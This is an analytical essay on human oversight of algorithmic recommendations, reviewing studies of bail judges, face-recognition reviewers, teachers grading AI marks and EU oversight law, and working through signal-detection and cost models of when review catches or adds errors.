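A reviewer can also go wrong by double-counting information she shares with the machine. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. The AI's effect depends partly on how much it adds to what she already knows, and partly on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Sele and Chugunova's participants risked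 making this mistake. If one of them read a profile, estimated 50 and saw that the model's estimate was also 50, the agreement should have reassured her very little, because both estimates came from the same nine facts.

In work on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) find that people respond too little to AI predictions, more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI. The best policy in their analysis lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, although showing the prediction adds almost nothing once the cases are divided this way. This policy removes most of the opportunities for wrongful overrides, but it leaves nobody to catch the AI's mistakes in the cases it decides.

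### Oversight as a legal duty

Lawmakers have nonetheless mostly favoured human oversight. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 14 of the AI Act goes further and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

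These duties do not apply yet, and an amending law has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they start on December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Article 14 does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch, and an organisation could satisfy much of it by appointing a trained person with a working override button. The bail judges had authority, training in the scoring system and complete freedom to override, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm. A legal survey of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms concludes more broadly that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms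 without fixing them. It proposes that, before the public reviews the plan, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

That proposal places the burden of proof sensibly, because the evidence against reviewers comes from particular tasks, and an agency that thinks its own staff do better could test them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a milder position in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The Supervisor warns that oversight in name only creates a false sense of security, and that overseers need real means to intervene.

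Fairness is one of the main reasons lawmakers want a person involved, but overseers have prejudices of their own. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from a discriminatory AI, with recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, or without AI. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override.

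This is a serious problem for using human oversight to prevent discrimination. An overseer whose prejudice matches the algorithm's bias sees nothing wrong with its recommendation, just as a reader who makes the same error as the model about a student profile sees no reason to change the estimate. If her prejudice is different, she may override fair recommendations and add a bias that the algorithm didn't have.

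Sele and Chugunova note that lawmakers want these laws to preserve human agency and accountability as well as improve accuracy. A defendant may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision to jail him, even if an algorithm would make fewer mistakes. Most participants in their study thought that a person should almost always monitor important algorithmic decisions, though some of the participants had just made their predictions worse by adjusting them. But a government that defends oversight on these grounds should not also promise that the overseer will catch the algorithm's errors.

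### The judges who beat the algorithm

Some reviewers can do well even when the average reviewer does badly. Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm when it released the same share of defendants as they did. This doesn't seem to have been luck, because judges' performance on the earlier half of their cases predicted their performance on the later half. A judge estimated to be one point worse than the algorithm on the earlier cases was about 0.7 points worse on the later ones.

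To find out what good judges do differently, the researchers divided all 62 into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. They classed a judge as low-skill if the estimated probability that she was worse than the algorithm was at least 90 percent, and as high-skill otherwise, so the high-skill group may include some judges who were worse. As a whole, the high-skill group lowered misconduct by about 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the low-skill group raised it by 3.5.

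The groups overrode the algorithm equally often, at the same risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the data it used. An office that watched only override rates could not have told them apart. Experience, a law degree, political party and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict skill either. Only a career in law enforcement did, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

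The groups differed in how they used side information. The researchers built a model of each group's habits that used the facts the algorithm also had to predict whom the judges would release. High-skill judges did better than their model, so whatever made them depart from it was useful. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs. They were less willing to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which was particularly predictive of misconduct, and more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which were. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while low-skill judges reported giving more to demographic facts, particularly race.

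Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of another defendant who was arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges lowered their release rate by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges barely changed theirs. The judge who heard the case was usually not the one who had released the arrested person.

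Some judges may seem better at predicting misconduct partly because they set release conditions that prevent it. High-skill judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment or supervision by pretrial services, while low-skill judges more often set monetary conditions. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a good record even if she is no better than the algorithm at predicting who is dangerous. That would still be a reason to keep judges involved, and arguably a better one, because a recommendation only to release or detain doesn't include such conditions.

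Always following the algorithm would mean losing the better decisions that the skilled judges make. They also tended to release white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk at more similar rates. But a court that wanted to give discretion only to these judges would have trouble identifying them. Even with more than three years of cases, the researchers considered most estimates for individual judges too imprecise to distinguish good judges from bad ones reliably, and the obvious credentials did not help identify them. Few agencies assign cases in a way that would allow such a comparison.

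Angelova and colleagues suggest two remedies. A court could regularly tell judges which of the defendants they released later committed misconduct, so that the judges learn which facts matter. Or it could build the facts that skilled judges use into the algorithm. That would extend some of those judges' advantage to every case and leave them with less to add.

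## Errors on borderline cases and errors on typical cases

Hotline workers could find the facts behind a faulty score in the county's records, but when an algorithm that is working as designed makes a wrong prediction about a defendant, the file often contains nothing that contradicts it. How well people catch errors therefore depends partly on the kind of error. It makes sense to sort errors by the score's distance from the cut-off, because reviewers can see that distance on the screen and agencies can use it to decide which cases a person should look at.

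### Why errors are frequent near the cut-off

Suppose that the correct scores at a hotline scatter around the displayed ones in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of two points. If a displayed score is one point from the cut-off, the correct score lies on the other side of it 31 percent of the time. If it is five points away, this happens in about 0.6 percent of cases, or 50 times less often. Those rare errors are also larger, since it takes an error of at least five points to carry a case that far across the line. (An error of that size can occur near the line too, but there a much smaller one is enough to change the recommendation.)

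Confident errors are probably more common than a bell curve suggests, because large errors tend to have separate causes, such as a failed database query, an extra zero typed by a clerk, or a family unlike any in the model's training data. The software calculates the score as if nothing had gone wrong, so users can't tell from the score that something has.

The pattern also depends on where the agency puts the cut-off. If the cut-off is where both answers are about equally likely, close to half of the recommendations right beside it will be wrong. But a county might flag every family with at least a one-in-five chance of serious harm, because missing a danger is worse than making a needless visit. About 80 percent of the families just above that cut-off will be safe. The county chose to accept those false alarms, so a reviewer who overrides every flag just above the cut-off because most are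 false alarms defeats its purpose.

### One reviewer on two kinds of case

The reviewer in the invented caseload of 1,000 corrected 40 of the algorithm's 100 errors and overrode 45 of its 900 right recommendations. Suppose that 200 of her cases are borderline and 800 are typical:

| | Borderline | Typical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong recommendations** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
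| **Corrections** | 30 (50%) | 10 (25%) | 40 (40%) |
| **Wrongful overrides** | 31 (22%) | 14 (2%) | 45 (5%) |
| **d′** | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| **Errors after review** | 61 | 44 | 105 |

The manager is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones on typical cases, which are far from the cut-off, although she would look better on borderline cases if judged by catch rates alone. She corrects half of the errors on borderline cases and only a quarter of those on typical ones, but she also overrides 22 percent of the right recommendations on borderline cases, against 2 percent on typical ones. Her d′ is 0 + 0.77, or about 0.8, on borderline cases, and −0.67 + 2.09, or about 1.4, on typical ones. She catches fewer errors on typical cases only because she needs much more doubt before she objects. Her criterion is about 1.4 on those cases and 0.4 on borderline ones.

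Her reluctance to object on typical cases makes sense. If she objected as readily on them as she does on borderline cases, she would correct 25 of the 40 errors instead of 10, but she would also override about 105 right recommendations instead of 14.

The overall d′ of 1.4 is also a little misleading. A reviewer who matched the number of overrides in each group but chose the cases at random would show no ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones within either group. Her overall d′ would still be about 0.6, because she would object more often where errors are more common. If an experiment mixes both kinds of case and reports a single d′, people may appear to be spotting errors when they have only noticed which cases are close.

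### Which cases people choose to check

A reviewer with limited time has to choose which cases to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, watched 12 people make this choice. All had graded student work in computer science or psychology. In workshops with three participants each, they had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

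Most of them started by regrading everything but soon found this impossible. When they discussed what they would do next time, all four groups wanted to concentrate on a subset. They picked out tests with zero or full marks, and answers unlike any other, because they expected the AI to do worse on these. One group also wanted to check students whom the AI had failed by giving them too few points. Some participants preferred the tests that were easiest or most fun to check.

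The graders were interested in very high and very low marks, and in odd answers, because they expected more errors there. They were also interested in scores near the pass mark because of what an error there would do to the student. One participant looked at tests with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students who might have failed because of an AI error, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group.

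Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors anyone caught, or whether the AI did worse on extreme marks. Twelve people's plans after one attempt are weak evidence about what reviewers do in a working office. Still, these graders wanted to check full marks, which are far from the pass line, so they wanted to look for confident errors without anyone telling them to. An interface that showed them only the AI's least certain marks would have prevented this, though one participant did ask to start with those.

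*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, conducted with the admissions office of a highly selective American university on 19,545 applications from its 2022 cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. They could use the score to decide where to spend their time, such as by reading high-scoring applications earlier or picking out one that might otherwise get little attention. No score automatically admitted or rejected an applicant.

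The researchers trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using a single year's applicants and the other using two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. They disagreed most in the middle of the scale and least at the extremes, partly because an applicant who gets a 10 from one model can only get the same score or a lower one from the other. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

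Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues can rule out an effect of much more than one point, but an effect of about one point remains possible. Because only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, an effect of that size would have raised their chances by about a quarter.

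A university that admits 5.4 percent of its applicants draws the line among the highest scores, so an applicant with a 5 is usually a clear rejection, not a borderline case. Applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model are more relevant here, and the study found no sign that a higher score helped them either.

Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but ignored small differences, and the experiment does not show which. Admission decisions have no agreed right answer, so the study cannot measure how often officers caught the model's errors, and the final decisions don't show which files they read most closely. The study does point to a problem with using scores to decide who gets a closer look. If a university sent everyone with a middling score to a second reader, two equally accurate models would select different applicants in many cases.

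### Which errors people catch

Face recognition allows a cleaner test, because researchers know whether two photographs show the same person. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. A stricter setting has a higher threshold, so the software wrongly matches fewer pairs of strangers, but the strangers it does match look more alike.

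In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder such pairs are for people. They took false matches from four commercial algorithms and sorted them by how strict a threshold each pair could pass. Pairs in the loosest range would pass a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers, but not one that lets through one in 10,000. The strictest range ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine false matches and three genuine ones, with no time limit and without seeing the algorithm's decisions.

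Volunteers missed 8.5 percent of the false matches in the loosest range and 21 percent in the strictest, and their d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection dropped by more than half, but in their results misses more than doubled, which is a smaller drop in detection. They also report that people used a less conservative criterion for the strictest range. That is doubtful, because the pairs appeared in random order and nobody knew which range they came from. Both measures are calculated with the same genuine pairs for every range, so both change whenever people miss more false matches.

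The paper sums up the result as about 80 percent detection with a d′ of about 1. Taken together, the two figures imply a great many wrongful rejections. In the notation used for the hotline reviewer,

z(wrongful-override rate) = z(catch rate) − d′

The z value for 80 percent is 0.84. Subtracting a d′ of exactly 1 would give −0.16, which corresponds to reviewers rejecting 44 percent of genuine matches. The more precise figures, 79 percent and a d′ of 1.24, give 33 percent, close to the third of genuine pairs that volunteers rejected.

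Suppose a border office reviews 10,000 matches, of which 10 are false. At the study's rates, its staff would catch eight impostors and turn away about 3,300 genuine travellers. Real staff should do better, because the study used the genuine pairs with the lowest scores above the strictest range and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Three quarters of its pairs also showed different people, which may have taught volunteers to answer "different".

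A stricter setting makes the whole system safer, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain. In a million comparisons between strangers, the threshold at the bottom of the loosest range lets through 1,000 false matches, and the one at the bottom of the strictest range lets through 10. At the study's miss rates, reviewers would accept nearly 90 of the 1,000 and two of the 10. The choice of algorithm also makes a difference. In the strictest range, d′ varied from 1.06 to 1.44 across four products of similar accuracy.

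For a system with a loose threshold, the false matches in the strictest range are its confident errors, because their scores are far above the threshold. People missed these most. Research on how people rate teaching videos found instead that they catch larger errors more often. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 videos on ten aspects of quality, from 1 to 5. The raters first worked alone, then saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, noted how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original, and analysed 26 of these planted errors.

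If a rater's disagreement with the AI counts as a catch, the raters caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the right scores. Their catch rate rose with the size of the error:

| Size of planted error | Caught | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| **2 points** | 29% | 0.7 |
| **3 points** | 41% | 1.1 |
| **4 points** | 55% | 1.4 |

Each d′ value is calculated from a catch rate and the same 10 percent false-alarm rate. The values suggest that raters were better at detecting larger errors, not just more likely to object. Even so, raters let almost half of the four-point errors pass, though these spanned the whole scale.

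Raters changed their own score in 21 percent of cases where the AI's score was a planted error, and in 17 percent of cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But every rater had already given a score before seeing the AI's, so someone who had given a 4 and disagreed with a planted 1 had no reason to change anything. In an office where the AI's score stands unless somebody replaces it, an error that someone noticed but didn't correct would remain. The study doesn't show how often that would happen.

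It also makes the reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers kept only planted errors that raters could verify from the video. One researcher decided the correct scores, partly using the AI's comments. When the researchers used the raters' consensus instead, the overall ability to tell planted errors from correct scores hardly changed.

The two studies probably got different results because their errors had different causes. Dong and colleagues changed the scores by hand, so nothing in the video made a planted score of 1 look plausible. The false face matches had high scores because the two people looked alike. A large error seems easy to catch when its cause lies outside the case, as with a planted score or the hotline's failed queries, and hard to catch when the case itself is misleading.

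### When person and machine make the same mistake

A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many machine errors she can catch. Suppose that a machine gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer, working alone, gets 200 wrong. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she will know the right answer to about 80 of the 100 cases it gets wrong. If the errors are so correlated that all of the machine's fall among her 200, she will know the right answer to none of them. She is right 80 percent of the time in both situations, but in the second her review can only add errors.

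Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what happens when a machine makes its errors on cases that people judge well or on cases that they judge badly. Their 58 participants were players of Stall Catchers, an online game for Alzheimer's research in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Working alone, the players recognised 75 percent of flowing vessels but only 57 percent of stalled ones.

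They then got help from a simulated AI assistant that was right on exactly 75 percent of the clips, making ten errors in each set of 40. In one version, nine of the ten errors were calling a flowing vessel stalled. In another, nine were the opposite mistake, and a third version made both mistakes equally often.

| Assistant's typical error | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Approximate d′ |
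|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls flowing vessels stalled** | 68% | 20% | 1.3 |
| **Both equally** | 56% | 23% | 0.9 |
| **Calls stalled vessels flowing** | 48% | 20% | 0.8 |

All three assistants were equally accurate, and players rejected correct advice from each about equally often. But they rejected far more wrong advice when it concerned flowing vessels, which they could recognise for themselves. Most players thought the assistant made both kinds of error equally often, so they were not doing this by working out its weakness. Their performance alone suggests that, without advice, they would have got about 75 percent of the clips in the first row right and 58 percent of those in the last. Seeing a wrong recommendation seems to have lowered their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points in each case.

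The weakest players gained the most from advice, with accuracy rising from 51 to 67 percent, but which assistant they had made no clear difference. It did make a difference for players of intermediate skill. Their accuracy rose from 70 to 80 percent with the assistant whose errors they could see, exceeding the assistant's own accuracy. It rose by about four points with either of the others, which could have been chance. The size of the larger gain is uncertain because only eight intermediate players used the assistant whose errors they could see.

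Some players used the advice as a cue to watch the clip again whenever it differed from their own answer. Inkpen and colleagues point out that a second look won't help if the player and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. A player who rewatches a grainy clip sees the same thing again. They also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which found that people and AI made largely the same types of mistake and that this limited the benefit of showing people the AI's confidence.

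A biology video in the study by Dong and colleagues shows how this could happen with experts. The narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged the mistake. If the AI had accepted it too, asking 12 people to review its rating would only have made everyone more confident.

None of these studies directly compares errors on borderline and typical cases. A proper comparison would need the same reviewers to check a working algorithm's own errors at various distances from its cut-off, with a known right answer for every case. It would also need to report wrongful overrides separately for borderline and typical cases. Edakoth and colleagues used real machine errors but hid the machine's decision. Dong and colleagues showed the AI's scores but planted the errors, and Inkpen and colleagues simulated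 the whole assistant. Sele and Chugunova used a real model's errors, but the model had no cut-off. Researchers have also studied whether reflection helps doctors more with complex diagnoses than with simple ones, but a case that is complex for a doctor need not be close to an algorithm's cut-off. It is plausible but untested that reviewers catch more errors near the cut-off while being worse at recognising them, as in the invented caseload.

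### Deciding which cases a person should see

When an agency cannot review every case, the obvious choice is to have people review the ones where the machine is least certain. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for when this works. The paper is purely theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but its reasoning applies to any recommendation.

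Let q be the probability that a recommendation is right, and L the loss from a wrong decision. If the agency accepts the recommendation without review, its expected loss is (1 − q)L. Review costs c, and afterwards there is still a probability r that the decision is wrong, so the expected loss with review is c + rL. Review pays when

c + rL < (1 − q)L

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

q < 1 − r − c/L

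The gain from reviewing a case is the difference between the two losses, (1 − q − r − c/L)L, where r includes both the errors a reviewer misses and the errors she introduces. In the invented caseload, the algorithm is right on 70 percent of the 200 borderline cases, and 61 are wrong after review, so r is 0.305. The gain is −0.005L on both borderline and typical cases, even before the reviewer is paid for her time, so her employer would do better not to ask her to review either kind.

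Now suppose that the reviewer is better and that each review costs 2 percent of the loss from an error (c/L = 0.02). In one group of borderline cases, the machine estimates that each recommendation has a 0.60 chance of being right, and this estimate is accurate. The cases are difficult for people too, so 30 percent of decisions are still wrong after review. In a second group, the machine estimates a 0.97 chance, but only 85 percent of its recommendations are right. People can easily see these errors, and only 2 percent of decisions are still wrong after review.

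| | Borderline group | Confident group |
|---|---|---|
| **q according to the score** | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| **True q** | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| **r** | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Review if q is below** | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| **Decision based on the score** | Review | Skip |
| **True gain from review** | 0.08L | 0.11L |

The agency reviews the borderline group and gains 0.08L per case. It skips the confident group because the score of 0.97 is just above the limit of 0.96, and so it misses a gain of 0.11L per case. The rule is sound, but the agency applied it to a score that was too confident.

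The lost gain depends on the reviewer as much as on the score. Reviewing the confident group helps only if r is below 0.13. If whatever misled the machine also misleads the reviewer, she might leave nearly all of the errors in place. With r at 0.15, review would lose 0.02L per case, and the agency would be right to skip the group, though its reason would be wrong. In the face-recognition study, reviewers caught 79 percent of the strictest false matches but rejected a third of the genuine pairs. At those rates, r would be about 0.31, and review would do considerable damage.

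Lonkar notes that the simple version of the rule omits differences between reviewers, delays while cases wait, and correlated errors. The rule also allows the loss, L, to vary from case to case, which matters for confident errors. Treating a family with a correct score of 19 as if it scored 4 is likely to be worse than treating an 18 as a 17. A higher loss makes c/L smaller and review more worthwhile.

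Choosing the most uncertain cases can also waste the reader's time, as the developers of a tool for academic hiring found. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) describes software that suggests an order for reading CVs and learns from a committee's judgements as it goes. Its "suggest next" button originally opened the CV closest to the boundary between relevant and irrelevant. This method, called uncertainty sampling, is a standard way to train a model with few examples.

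The team simulated the tool with 300 artificial CVs, half of them relevant. After 120 judgements on CVs chosen in this way, a committee would have had to read 82 percent of the pile to find 95 percent of the relevant candidates. The figure would have been 69 percent if the tool had picked the 120 at random, and 65 percent with no judgements. The button had mostly picked irrelevant CVs that the committee could otherwise have skipped. Only 22 of the 120 were relevant, so the committee still had to find at least 121 more to reach 95 percent.

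Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the method, so the button now moves between four bands of scores and visits the two middle bands twice as often as the extremes. However, the old method was the only one in the simulation that never missed a relevant CV, whereas random selection missed 3 to 4 percent. The audit also concerns which CVs train the model most efficiently, not which machine errors a person would catch, and no real committee took part. Its lesson for review is mainly about c, since reading the uncertain cases takes time away from the rest of the pile.

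Another advantage of moving between bands is that people review some of the confident cases. If they see only uncertain cases, an agency can't discover that a confidence score of 0.97 should be 0.85, because nobody finds the errors. Agarwal and Moehring favour letting the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high. That policy has this weakness unless someone also checks a random sample of those cases.

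Such a sample corrects very few errors by itself. A random check of 40 of the 800 typical cases in the invented caseload would find two errors on average. But the agency can use the sample to test whether its scores are accurate. Among 50 recommendations from the group scored at 0.97, it should expect one or two errors if the score is accurate, and seven or eight if only 85 percent are right. At c/L = 0.02, the 50 checks cost as much as one wrong decision. If only 85 percent are right and the group contains another 950 cases, reviewing those cases would save the equivalent of about 100 wrong decisions, assuming the reviewers are as good as in the example.

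The people checking the sample need a way to establish the right answer, preferably before they see the recommendation. If they only glance at the score and the file, they may miss the same errors as an ordinary reviewer, and the sample will make the algorithm look more accurate than it is.

A sample with no errors also provides only limited evidence that errors are rare. Lonkar gives the standard formula, in which n independent checks with no errors let the agency be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With 100 clean checks, that limit is about 3 percent. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 clean checks. Because the checks have to be independent, 100 invoices from one supplier, all with the same layout, provide much less evidence than 100 from different suppliers.

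## Why reviewers let a wrong recommendation stand

The reviewer in the invented caseload leaves 60 of the algorithm's 100 errors in place. She may have skimmed those files and missed problems she would have seen if she had slowed down. She may have read every page and found nothing that contradicted the recommendation. Or she may have had doubts but kept them to herself, because objecting was a nuisance or because she assumed the software was more likely to be right. A reflection prompt could help in the first case but not in the second, where the file contains no sign of the error. In the third, whether it helps depends on why she kept quiet.

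### A wrong mark with the answer beside it

*Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes a task in which nobody lacked information. Each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one was right and the work deserved a 2.

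Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 was three points off.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (fair mark 8)** | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (p = 0.003) |
| **Too lenient (fair mark 2)** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (p = 0.69) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 22 percent larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, and about 14 percent larger without adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval (−0.63 to +0.41) includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. There is better evidence that the direction of the error matters in an analysis of both versions together, where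 the label's effect differed between them.

The gap was already 1.4 points when the mark came from a colleague, on a task that required little more than counting ticks. The AI label added 0.3 points, so most of this failure has nothing to do with AI. Some of it may have been deliberate, because teachers tended to mark generously, and one who gave 4 to work that deserved 2 may have counted correctly. In the comments, one teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year.

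Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because harshness makes a grader look competent. After giving their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and reasoning on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers calculated how much of the label's effect on harsh marks passed through each rating, and attributed 73 percent to perceived ability and 47 percent to perceived responsibility. (The ratings overlap, so the shares can add up to more than 100.)

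The teachers' answers don't fit this explanation well. They rated the AI as less able than the colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient. The gap was smaller for harsh marks because teachers rated the harsh colleague lower than the lenient one, while their ratings of the AI were about the same. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign that harshness made the AI look better, but the result may reflect teachers' dislike of a harsh colleague as much as their respect for a harsh AI.

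The 73 percent figure comes from multiplying the label's effect on the ability rating by the relation between that rating and the gap. Teachers rated the AI lower, so the first number should be negative, and the product can be positive only if the second is negative too. That would mean teachers who rated the grader's ability higher corrected its harsh mark more fully, which contradicts the explanation. Goulas and colleagues write at one point that the AI label went with higher perceived ability, but the ratings they describe elsewhere show the opposite.

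Teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, and someone who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. In a medical classification task in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants who accepted more of an AI's bad advice also found it more helpful (r = 0.43). Both this correlation and the one among the teachers could run in either direction. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said she was most surprised by the contrast between what teachers said about AI and what they did. The effect of the label on harsh marks is reasonably secure because the researchers assigned the label at random, but the reason for the effect is still unclear.

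### A price on objecting

A reviewer may also let an error stand because accepting it is less work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as one type of emissions in 2020. The researchers had chosen the values themselves. Workers answered "correct" or "incorrect" for ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven answers. Four of those seven tables had wrong values.

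The experiment randomly varied whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, and whether workers who answered "incorrect" had to type in the right value. It also randomly gave half of the workers the chance to earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate tenth.

The quality of the first three values made no difference to how people judged the rest. This is a little surprising given Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion, but these workers always had the source table in front of them and could judge each value on its own.

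The bonus made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to earn. It was worth 7.5 pence to the average worker, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a substantial bonus.

The requirement to supply the right value did change behaviour. Workers who had to type it in objected less often and accepted more wrong values. A small calculation shows why this need not involve any carelessness. Let D be a worker's doubt, meaning the probability she gives to the AI's value being wrong. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to her and that objecting costs her k in extra effort. Accepting is worth 1 − D on average, and objecting is worth D − k, so she objects when

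D > (1 + k)/2

If objecting takes no extra effort (k = 0), she objects whenever she thinks the value is more likely wrong than right. If k is 0.2, she needs to be 60 percent sure that it is wrong. If she is only 55 percent sure, she accepts the value even though she thinks it is probably wrong. Removing the extra box would help immediately, but asking her to think harder would help only if it raised her doubt above 60 percent.

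In signal detection terms, the requirement raises a reviewer's criterion for overriding but doesn't change her sensitivity, so she should also make fewer wrongful overrides, and this is what happened. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68 percent against 66, p = 0.028), although the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. In their abstract, they warn that the requirement led people to accept wrong values, but they don't mention the wrongful overrides it prevented. Preventing those would matter much more in an ordinary caseload, where far fewer than four in seven recommendations are wrong.

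Requiring workers to supply a better value may also have shown some of them that the AI was right. A worwho looks for a better value and finds only the AI's learns that her objection was mistaken. This could explain the drop in wrongful overrides without any reluctance to type, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag wrong values and another supply the right ones, which would remove the extra work of flagging an error but also this accidental check.

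Hotline workers need a supervisor's approval before closing a mandatory call, which is a similar obstacle to overriding a label. If they respond as these online workers did, they will keep more wrong labels and more right ones, and the county has to decide whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than pay. About 44 percent of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical among them caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more of the correct values. Scepticism helped because four of the seven values were wrong, so the sceptics' advantage might shrink or reverse with a more reliable AI.

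### When checking seems a waste of time

Objecting has a cost that a reviewer pays only when she objects, but she pays for checking whether or not she finds anything. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses this to argue that a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate. She can decide from the signal alone, or pay a cost C to find out the truth. If a right decision is worth 1, relying on the signal is worth 1 − D and checking is worth 1 − C. She therefore checks only when

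D > C

A more accurate AI usually leaves the reviewer with less doubt, so she checks less often and catches fewer of the remaining errors. The table uses the model's formula for the signal, with half of the candidates in the pool suitable and C set to 0.1.

| AI's accuracy alone | Candidates she checks | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 80% | 1.0% |
| **85%** | 49% | 1.6% |
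| **95%** | 16% | 0.9% |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 75 to 85 percent increases final errors by more than half. Raising it further reduces them, because the AI then makes few errors for the reviewer to miss.

The recruiter in this model saves time on checks for a sensible reason, not out of laziness or inattention. Her total loss, counting both the time spent checking and the errors, falls from 0.090 per candidate with the weakest AI to 0.065 with the middle one. An employer who valued errors and time as she does would agree with her choice. People who care more about the errors than she does are worse off, such as a good candidate whom she rejects.

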